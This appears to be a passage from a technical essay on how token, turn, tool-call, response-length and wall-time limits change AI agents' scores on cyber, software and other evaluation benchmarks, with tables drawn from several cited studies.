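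McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus on this network for two of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. They suggest that Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had got as far as it could, at a low score, while Mythos Preview did so because it was already completing most of the steps. Readers need the height of the curve as well as its slope to tell these cases apart.

### Where the straight line comes from

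In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues look at individual tasks to explain why success rises so steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. The number of tokens needed to succeed at a given task varies rather little on a logarithmic scale, so the success curve for that task is roughly S-shaped. The model almost never succeeds below a certain budget, and above it the curve rises fairly quickly to the model's usual success rate.

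A benchmark averages many such curves. Suppose it has ten tasks, and a model typically needs 100,000 tokens for the easiest and twice as many for each task after that, up to about 51 million for the hardest. Each doubling of the budget then lets the model solve one more task and adds about ten points. The average rises in a nearly straight line with each doubling, although no single task's curve has that shape. The line goes flat after the tenth task because no tasks are left to solve.

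Extending the line beyond the tested range is therefore risky. The next doubling adds the usual number of points only if the benchmark contains tasks that need that many tokens and that the model can solve. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions improved throughout, but the gains per doubling shrank in the later part of the range.

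Looking at individual tasks can also save money. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of AI models. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, could use up to about 27 billion. But the short runs couldn't reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is often more important to an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities.

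### Longer tasks need more tokens

Tasks that take a skilled person longer tend to need larger token budgets. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The two follow a power law, meaning that one is proportional to the other raised to an exponent, which AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task makes it less likely that the pattern comes from agents wasting tokens on long tasks.

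AISI gives an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't say whether it applies to human time or to tokens. If tokens grow as human time to that power, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If human time grows as tokens to that power, the task needs 10 to 27 times as many. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. Only the second reading fits a rise from thousands to millions of tokens for 60 times the human time.

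Other studies disagree about whether tokens grow faster or slower than human time. *Think Fast* (2026) studied how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, but it also measured task difficulty in reasoning tokens. It found that tasks that take people ten times as long correspond to about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a public collection of mathematical programming problems, most models' tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than the time of the fastest human solvers. That result covers only problems that a model solves fairly reliably, so it may leave out those that would require the longest search.

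In all three studies, longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, whatever the exact exponent. By AISI's rule of thumb, 2.5 million tokens is enough for work that takes an expert about an hour, and few serious code audits are that short.

Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that people often read too much into such curves. As long as an agent's cost stays at about the same fraction of the human cost, a rising token count only means that larger tasks take more work. This is different from spending more and more on a task of the same size to get a slightly better result. If this argument is right, a low cap on long tasks is more like stopping the agent before it finishes the work than denying it extra thinking time.

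### METR's contrasting evidence from software tasks

AISI and Irregular cite work by METR suggesting that the gains from very large budgets may not hold for all software tasks. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget it had used until then, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It concluded that the models in its comparison were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

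METR's numbers are hard to compare with AISI's. METR used such a large budget partly because its scaffold consumed more tokens per action with this model's interface, and it warns against comparing absolute token counts between models. The model is also from November 2025, around the time that AISI and Irregular say agents' ability to use large budgets changed.

The tasks could also explain a flat curve. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours and 40 minutes. By AISI's rule of thumb, such tasks use several million tokens, so flattening at around 5 million tokens is roughly what one would expect. More tokens wouldn't help much if the remaining tasks were beyond the model's ability for other reasons.

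Larger budgets do seem to help on much longer software tasks. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On work that would take an engineer weeks, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. The contrast between METR's and AISI's findings therefore probably reflects task length and model ability more than any general difference between software and cyber work.

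### Why a cap hides more of a newer model's ability

McFadyen and colleagues separately measure three ways a newer model can improve on an older one. Reach is the share of tasks the model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks it reaches. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed.

They estimated how each of these changes with a model's release date. The table shows their results as the difference between the oldest and newest models tested, on a task of average difficulty.

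| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Output tokens needed by the newest model, compared with the oldest | Reliability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | +49 | 25% | +22 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | 67% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | 51% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | 81% | +10 |

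The three kinds of progress look different under a token cap. If newer models were only more efficient, they would reach the same scores as older ones with fewer tokens. A low cap would show the whole improvement and even exaggerate it, because the older models would catch up with a larger budget. Improvements in reach, however, may not appear until the budget is large, because the tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be harder and often need a lot of tokens.

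Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On AISI's cyber tasks, the newest model needed only a quarter of the tokens on tasks it could solve, so a cap limits it less often on easy tasks. Part of that difference arises because the models solved different sets of tasks, but on the 27 tasks that every model solved, the newest still needed only about 40% of the tokens. A cap lowers newer models' scores most on hard tasks.

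These figures are averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

### Time horizons under a low and a high cap

Evaluators often summarise progress with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR plots an agent's success against task length, fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. AISI uses 80% for its cyber tasks.

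A token cap lowers success on the tasks that determine a model's time horizon. AISI estimated that the best available models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Twenty times the tokens thus gave about seven times the horizon for the best models and six times for that one. If the horizon grew as a power of the budget, the exponent would be about 0.6 to 0.65, just below the range of 0.7 to 1.0 that AISI found for human time and tokens. The match is loose, but it suggests that the horizon under the low cap mostly measures how much work fits into 2.5 million tokens.

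The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The horizon at 50 million tokens is still clearly much longer than at 2.5 million.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at the low cap doubled every 4.7 months. With a 60% steeper trend, it would double about every 2.9 months.

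AISI still uses the low cap of 2.5 million tokens in its published trend. Keeping the cap fixed makes new results comparable with old ones. Without it, models also succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because the fitted curve needs some failures on long tasks to show where success drops off. METR's note on metrics also mentions using a fixed budget to keep scores far enough apart to distinguish the models.

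These are good reasons for a cap if the purpose is to rank models or track what they can do with a small budget. But a capped result doesn't estimate what a model can do with a large budget, and AISI says the cap understates this. METR's usual approach is closer to estimating large-budget performance. It tries to give models enough tokens to reach a plateau, and checks after the runs whether the budget was sufficient. This works only if the curve levels off and the suite has long enough tasks. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

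Even the low cap is becoming less useful for telling the strongest models apart. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same for the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

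## What turn and tool-call limits do

Many evaluations limit turns or tool calls instead of tokens. Both are easy to count and don't depend on prices or on how a provider counts tokens. But the amount of work in a turn or tool call varies, so a limit that one agent never reaches can stop another halfway through the task.

### How much fits into a turn

Suppose an agent is about to test the invented unpacking tool from the first section on 40 malformed archives. It could do this in at least three ways.

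| Way of working | Turns | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| One archive per turn | 40 | 40 |
| Ten tool calls per turn, one archive each | 4 | 40 |
| One script that tests all the archives | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 20 turns, an agent that tests one archive per turn gets through only half the archives, while an agent that makes ten calls per turn or uses a script finishes easily. With a limit of 20 tool calls, the agent that makes ten calls per turn also tests only half, and only the script tests them all.

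Small steps have an advantage too, because the agent sees each result before it chooses the next test. If the third archive crashes the tool, an agent that tests one at a time has made three calls, while one that tests ten at once has made ten. A turn limit favors batching because all ten calls can share one turn. A call limit doesn't, and it penalizes calls that turn out to be unnecessary.

Real agents differ in the same way. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five agents could find a vulnerability in Android apps and submit an exploit for it. Hidden checks then determined whether the exploit broke one of the app's security rules. Each agent had two runs at each of 50 set-ups, which varied the app, the attacker's position and access to the source code.

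| Agent | Median turns | Median tool calls | Average calls per turn | Set-ups with a successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 136 | 2.1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 130 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 128 | 220 | 2.0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 106 | 144 | 1.3 | 14 |
| GLM-5.2 | 108 | 121 | 1.1 | 10 |

A limit of 100 turns would have cut short at least half of GLM-5.2's runs but at most half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A limit of 125 tool calls would have done the reverse. Even if an evaluator chose between these limits for convenience, the choice would determine which model was handicapped.

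The scaffold may explain some of the differences, since the Claude models ran in Claude Code and the others in OpenCode. But GPT-5.6 Sol made about twice as many calls per turn as GLM-5.2, and both ran in OpenCode. The counts also include failed runs and runs in which the model refused to continue (42.4% of the runs for Opus 5), so they don't show how many turns a successful audit takes.

In practice, only a two-hour time limit applied. The settings for some runs also listed a maximum of 30 iterations, but the scaffolds didn't enforce it. Of the 62 such runs with a recorded turn count, 60 went past 30 turns.

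### Why tokens grow faster than turns

The formula used earlier for models A and B covered both input and output. Its input part, for a prompt of *p* tokens and *a* tokens added per turn, comes from a simple sum. The model reads *p* tokens in the first turn, *p* + *a* in the second, and *p* + (*n* − 1)*a* in turn *n*, so the prompt appears *n* times and the added text 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times. The total input is therefore

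*I*(*n*) = *np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *p* = 10,000 and *a* = 2,000, 50 turns use 2.95 million input tokens and 100 turns use 10.9 million. Doubling the turns multiplies input tokens by 3.7, although the conversation is only about 208,000 tokens long by the last turn.

If an agent batches the same 100 calls into 25 turns, each turn adds 8,000 tokens and the input comes to 2.65 million tokens, about a quarter as much. Token limits, like turn limits, therefore put an agent that works in small steps at a disadvantage.

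Caching lowers the price of repeated text, but the cached tokens still count toward a limit on total tokens. At the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, 10.9 million input tokens would cost $21.80 without a cache and about $1.50 if the provider had cached everything from earlier turns.

In Zhang and colleagues' 100 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 97% of the 1.24 billion input tokens were cached. The input alone would have cost about $6,200 at full price, but the estimated cost of the runs, including output, was $1,773. The logs don't count cached tokens in the same column for every model. For Opus 5's 100 runs, they list less than a million input tokens and another 2.04 billion cached tokens in a separate column, so a limit based only on the "input" column would hardly have affected that model.

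Compaction, in which the scaffold replaces old history with a summary, does reduce the count. Suppose the scaffold in the 100-turn example compacts after every 25 turns, keeping only the prompt and a 4,000-token summary. The run then uses about 3.9 million input tokens, including those for writing the summaries. Without compaction, that many tokens would last only 58 turns. Compaction therefore allows more turns under a token limit, but the summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later.

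### Scores at different turn limits

Because long runs use so many tokens, stopping only the longest ones can save a lot of money. If three runs in the example above take 50 turns and a fourth takes 100, stopping the fourth at 50 reduces the total input of all four by 40%.

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) measured such savings for three models from 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They ran each model without a limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns it had used. At the 75th percentile, costs fell by 24% to 68% with little loss in the share of tasks solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest saving and solved slightly more tasks than without a limit.

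With the limit at the 25th percentile, Gemini's performance fell sharply, while Claude 4 Sonnet's and GPT-4.1's declined more gradually. Gemini had used the fewest turns without a limit, so its limits were probably also the lowest in number of turns. Another strategy started with a low limit and extended it once if the agent hadn't finished. Compared with giving every task the higher limit from the start, this saved another 12% to 24% and solved about as many tasks or more.

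These savings are hard to generalise for three reasons. The prices that Gao and Peng list include no discount for cached input, so the savings could be smaller with caching. Agents also had up to three attempts to produce a patch, which may have reduced the effect of the limits. Finally, each turn included a reminder of the number of turns left, so the results don't separate the effect of the limit from that of the reminder.

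Irregular's cyber tests, which AISI reported alongside its own, allowed up to 1,000 turns. Success rates for newer models kept rising at the higher turn limits, while older models gained less. Irregular, like AISI, used a form of compaction. Without it, 1,000 turns would use about a billion input tokens at the figures in the example above, including 2 million in the last turn.

A limit of 1,000 turns is a poor guide to what a run will cost. The average cost of a run under Irregular's limit ranged from less than $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest, partly because runs on easy tasks end sooner.

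A low turn limit doesn't always save money. On difficult tasks, Irregular measured the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It fell at first as the turn limit rose, because more runs had enough turns to succeed. Beyond some point it rose again, as AISI and Irregular had expected, because extra turns mostly extend runs that have already gone wrong.

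*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) plots scores at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns on 406 office tasks, such as preparing a workbook from a folder of files. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average weighted share of requirements that the agent's work meets. The full records also show how many turns each model needed to reach a score of 40.

| Model | Turns to reach a score of 40 |
|---|---|
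| GPT-6 Astra | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42 |

A run contributes to the curve only once it has ended, so at the 16-turn mark, an agent that finishes excellent work in turn 17 counts the same as one that never produces anything. Unlike Inspect's treatment of unfinished work, this favors agents that finish in a few large turns.

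The scaffold also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.9 in the researchers' own scaffold, 48.6 in Pi and 40.7 in OpenCode. Changing its reasoning effort from high to low hardly affected the final score. Wei and colleagues note that they didn't match the scaffolds' token use, and each scaffold had its own prompts and tools, so the comparison can't show whether one scaffold simply did more work per turn.

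### Limits on tool calls

An evaluator can limit a single kind of call without ending the run. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) did this with an agent that searches a document collection to answer questions. After the agent used its allowed searches, the scaffold removed the search tool and the model had to answer with what it had found. The table shows the average percent accuracy of six models from 2024 and 2025. TriviaQA questions ask for single facts, while the other two question sets require combining information from several documents.

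| Question set | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No search limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59 | 68 | 72 | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 56 | 71 | 75 | 75 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17 | 25 | 28 | 34 |

McCleary and Ghawaly's conclusion that accuracy levels off after about three searches holds for the average on HotpotQA, but on the other two datasets, removing the limit added another 5 or 6 points.

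The averages also hide large differences between models. With one search on TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini answered 85.7% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 54.5%. Without a search limit, they scored 86.4% and 86.0%. The one-search test mostly measured how well each model could manage with a single search, not how well it can answer the questions.

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) set a much stricter call limit. Its tasks use invented accounting, email, file and calendar records, and a checker proves the minimum number of calls each one needs. The agent may make two calls more than this minimum and take two turns more than its call limit, so a task that needs six calls has a limit of eight calls and ten turns. The researchers also switched off parallel calls, so the agent could not batch them.

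Under such a limit, an agent that makes three unnecessary calls fails even if it could otherwise finish the task. The software stops the agent as soon as it has too few calls left to finish. This makes sense for measuring efficiency, but it's a poor model of a code audit, where nobody knows the minimum number of calls in advance and most searches find nothing useful.

Of the 3,725 failed runs that Xu and colleagues graded, 91.5% ended at a limit or at one of these early stops, and only 5.5% ended with a wrong conclusion. Half of the failed runs exceeded the call limit or a 128,000-token budget that included cached input. The turn limit never ended a failed run. The researchers didn't vary the call limit, so it isn't clear how many of these runs would have succeeded with more calls.

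On the longest tasks, the call limit hardly mattered because the agents ran out of tokens first. The success rate was 91.2% on tasks that needed 2 calls, 87.5% at 6 and 85.0% at 14, but zero at 30. The 30-call tasks allowed 32 calls, but no agent made more than 23. Of the 80 runs, 69 exceeded the token budget.

In a related test, a program made nearly all the calls on 30-call tasks by following the references from one record to the next. Success rose from zero to 96.6%, and average use fell from about 130,000 tokens to 21,000, because the model needed only about two turns instead of twenty and the scaffold didn't resend the history after every call. This doesn't show that the models could have followed the whole chain themselves.

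### Caps on the length of a response

Since turns vary so much in size, an evaluator might want to cap how much a model can write in each one. Xu and colleagues set this cap at 1,024 tokens and ended a run if any response reached it. In successful runs, 99% of responses had at most 476 tokens. This is little evidence that the cap was high enough for the failed runs, because a run could succeed only if none of its responses reached the cap.

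The cap mattered most when the model had many tools to choose from. Raising the number of tool descriptions from 8 to 128 lowered success by 12.3 points on average. To find out why, the researchers took the six model set-ups that the cap had cut off most often and ran them with caps of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The larger set of tools lowered success by 43.7 points with the low cap, but by only 2.7 points with the high one.

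An earlier test with two such set-ups used a smaller increase, to 4,096 tokens. That cap still cut off 20% to 25% of the runs with many tools, and the loss shrank only from 23.6 to 21.3 points. An evaluator who had stopped there might have concluded that the cap wasn't the problem.

Much of the problem came from reasoning tokens, which count towards the cap with some providers. For nine set-ups, the logs record what the model had written if the cap cut off its first response. This happened 171 times, and in 120 of those cases the model had produced only reasoning and hadn't started a tool call or an answer. However, 95 of the 120 came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the nine set-ups never had a first response cut off. The cap therefore mainly hurts reasoning models that reason at length before they act. In a code audit, it could also stop a model that writes a long test script in one turn.

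The grader checked each run's requirements in order and recorded 849 failures as "selection". None of these runs contained a tool call, and the response cap had ended 838 of them. Readers could easily misread the label as meaning that the model had chosen the wrong tool.

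## How wall-time limits bring in speed and hardware

Under a wall-time limit, an agent can do less work when each turn takes longer, whereas a limit of 50 turns allows the same work whether a turn takes ten seconds or two minutes. With a wall-time limit, the same agent can pass an audit on one day and fail it on another because the provider's servers were busier or the evaluator's machine compiled the code more slowly.

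### Where the time goes

| Part of the run | What happens | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The container (an isolated environment for the run) and the scaffold start | The evaluator's machines |
| Queueing | A request waits for the model server | The provider's load |
| Generation | The model writes its response | The model (how many tokens) and the provider (how fast) |
| Retries | The scaffold resends failed or rejected requests | The provider, and how many runs the evaluator starts at once |
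| Tool execution | Builds, tests and searches run | The model (which commands) and the evaluator's machines (how fast) |

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own hardware are also the provider.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured these parts for Claude Code on software tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 through a cloud service and GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor. Depending on the model, set-up took 31% to 48% of the elapsed time, the model 40% to 45%, and tools 13% to 24%. The set-up figure excludes downloading the container images, which averaged 3.5 GB. Test runs took more of the shell time than any other kind of command.

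Elapsed time also varies by chance. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent produced a different solution each time. A five-minute limit would have stopped only the first run.

Other studies found that tools took a larger share of the time. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured an average of 39% on three coding benchmarks, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found 13% to 48%, plus up to 9% for the scaffold's own processing. *TraceLab* (2026) found that 18.6% of the time taken by tool calls in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was spent outside the tool's own execution, which can include waiting for permission or starting a shell. Tools will probably take a large share of the time in an audit that compiles a large project many times.

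Studies also start and stop the clock at different points. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports times on Terminal-Bench that include preparation, grading and clean-up, but its times on another benchmark leave out set-up and grading. If set-up takes 48% of the total, including it nearly doubles the reported time.

### One audit under four conditions

Suppose an agent has 60 minutes to find a flaw and submit a file that triggers it. The clock starts when the container is ready. The agent needs 60 turns, in which it writes 90,000 tokens, builds the project five times and spends six minutes on other commands.

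When the model server is quiet, it generates 75 tokens per second and each turn waits two seconds in a queue. When it's busy, it generates 50 tokens per second, and queueing and retries add ten seconds per turn. A build takes four minutes on a fast machine and seven on a slow one.

| Minutes | Quiet server, fast machine | Busy server, fast machine | Quiet server, slow machine | Busy server, slow machine |
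|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Queueing and retries | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Builds | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Other commands | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wall time | 48 | 66 | 63 | 81 |
| Result with 60 minutes of wall time | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Working time | 46 | 56 | 61 | 71 |
| Result with 60 minutes of working time | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The agent needs to do the same work in all four cases, but under the wall-time limit it passes only if the server is lightly loaded and the machine is fast.

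With a limit on working time, which excludes queueing and retries, the agent also passes when it uses the busy server with the fast machine. But the slower generation still adds ten minutes, and slow builds still count toward the limit.

Results on Gaia2, a benchmark introduced in *ARE* (2025), show how much generation speed can still matter. In Gaia2, an agent handles everyday tasks in simulated apps, and some tasks require it to act at the right moment. The default clock works much like working time, since it counts the model's response time but not time lost to repeated server errors. On the time-sensitive tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 8.2% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0%. When the simulation counted every action as one second, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 26.7% and GPT-5 scored 34.4%. GPT-5 chose better actions than Claude Sonnet 4, but under the default clock it took too long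 to choose them.

An evaluator could also remove the effect of generation speed, for example by counting every 75 output tokens as one second, however long they took to generate. For the model's part of the run, this would be a token budget expressed in seconds.

### Short and long time limits on scientific tasks

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each of four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent had to choose a suitable specialist model from several published ones and write the code to run it. The researchers limited time instead of steps because a step can be anything from reading a file to training a model.

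On three of the tasks, the specialist model does better than the language model alone, and the score is the share of the gap between them that the agent closes. A score of 1 means the agent matches the specialist. The table shows how the average score changed when the limit rose from 5 to 20 minutes. The second column includes only configurations (combinations of settings such as the prompt and the model) with at least one completed run under every limit.

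| Model | Change, all completed runs | Change, matched configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (small) | −0.067 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (medium) | −0.030 | −0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (large) | +0.025 | +0.036 |

Runs that exceeded the time limit received no score instead of a zero, so these averages cover only completed runs. With more time, more runs finish, and some of the additional ones are weak, which makes it look as if more time made the two smaller models worse. When Wiedmann and colleagues required at least three completed runs under every limit, the small model scored 0.81 with 5 minutes and 0.82 with 20. Completion rates rose with the time limit for all three models, so counting timeouts as zero would probably have shown that more time helped all of them.

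The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 5, which was much more sensitive to the time limit. They measured sensitivity as an effect size, the range of average scores across the three limits divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. It was 1.6 to 1.9 for Sonnet 5, depending on the task, and 0.1 to 0.5 for the large Qwen model. A model with steadier runs gets a larger effect size for the same change in score, so the two models may differ less in actual score change than in effect size.

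Faster generation might seem to explain the difference, since a faster model gets more done per minute. The timings don't support this.

| Model | Tokens per second | Turns per minute | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 127 | 7.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83 | 6.0 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70 | 6.1 | 55% |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 94 | 6.0 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 3.6 | 73% |

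Sonnet 5 generated text about as fast as the medium Qwen model and took the fewest turns per minute. All five models spent 54% to 73% of their time waiting for tools. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that the time limit mostly restricts how much code an agent can run.

Their argument rules out faster generation as the explanation but doesn't establish the actual explanation. The timings are a clue, since they imply that Sonnet 5 spent about 12 seconds per turn on tools and the large Qwen model about 5. If Sonnet 5's turns start longer computations, a faster machine for running code would probably help it more than a faster model server would.

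### How often time runs out

The share of runs that a time limit stops varies a lot between benchmarks. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, rising to 6.4% on the hardest tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), however, agents were still working when the 90-minute limit ended 518 of the 660 unresolved runs. Its rankings therefore partly reflect how quickly each agent makes progress, as the paper points out.

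The share of runs stopped by a time limit also varies between models. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a session's time limit stopped 8.7% to 12.6% of a 31-billion-parameter model's runs, depending on the tasks and hardware, but only 0.3% of a much smaller model's. Time limits affect weak agents as well as slow models. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, found that the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they submitted wrong answers.

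In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2 with its usual time and memory limits and then without them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of these models solved.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
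| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were about equal with limits, but GPT-5.2 was 8 points ahead without them. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.6 also changed places, but each score has an uncertainty of around 4 points, so that could be chance. The researchers removed the time and memory limits together, so their effects can't be separated. Time probably mattered more, since most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out, including a build of the game Doom and several that involve training models.

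Gupta and colleagues traced some of the lost time to how evaluators run their tests. If too many runs share one model server, requests take longer and fail more often. Runs on the same machine also share its network connection, so each takes longer to download the software it needs. Running more tests in parallel to finish sooner can therefore lower the scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview similarly warns that, when timeouts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are tight, differences in generation speed can hide gains in ability. The model scored 92.1% in an extra test with a four-hour limit, but that test also used corrected versions of the tasks, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

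### Killed containers and extra resources

The evaluator's hardware can change the score even if time never runs out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with processor and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. A container can have separate settings for the amount the system guarantees and the maximum the container may use.

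Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could make the system kill the container. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of such infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. When a container needs more processor time than its limit allows, Kubernetes, the software Anthropic used, normally slows it down instead of killing it. Under a time limit, that slowdown could still turn a success into a timeout.

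Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement.

At first, the extra room mainly prevented crashes. When the cap rose to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

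When the resource cap went from three times the recommended amount to none, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from something else. Anthropic attributes it to approaches that the extra resources made possible, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

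More memory helps some models more than others. On a task to fit a statistical model, some models start by installing the standard Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit. In a code audit, a model that builds the whole project with sanitizers could also run out of memory, while one that compiles only the file it suspects might not.

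The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally. The variation is probably because the model's servers respond more slowly in heavy traffic.

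Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that crash. Gupta and colleagues count them all as failures, so hardware problems can lower a model's score. *Benchmarks as Software* leaves infrastructure errors, about 27% of the runs, out of its failure analysis. Excluding them is fairer to the model if crashes happen at random. But a model can also cause a crash by installing large packages, and excluding those runs would hide a real weakness.

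### When wall time is the right limit

A time limit makes sense when the agent will have a real deadline. If a company allows one hour for an automated audit before each software release, it needs to know what the agent finds in that hour with the provider and machines the company will use. Slow generation and a habit of running long builds are then real disadvantages. The agent also has to keep track of the time, an ability that *AgentTime* (2026) tests separately.

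*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting how often an agent misses the deadline and how its success rate changes with the deadline's length, both on stated hardware. Speed and thoroughness are different strengths, and a single deadline may not separate them, so *TML-Bench* (2026) sets limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes on data science tasks. The short limit tests whether an agent can produce a basic solution quickly, and the longer ones test whether it can improve that solution.

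Time limits also restrict work that uses few tokens. An agent can start a fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs in search of a crash, with one short command and then wait ten hours. This would use very little of a token budget, although the machine could do much of the search in that time. To give two agents comparable resources in such an audit, the evaluator has to limit machine time as well as tokens.

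Wall time is a poor main limit for comparing what models can do. Results may not be reproducible even with the same model and tasks, because providers can change how fast they serve a model, as *cua-speedrun* (2026) points out about its own timings. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) accepts wall-time comparisons only between models on the same hardware with the same configuration. Even then, hardware that suits one model may slow down another.

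Evaluators can still use a generous time limit as a backstop. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its execution times varied a lot.

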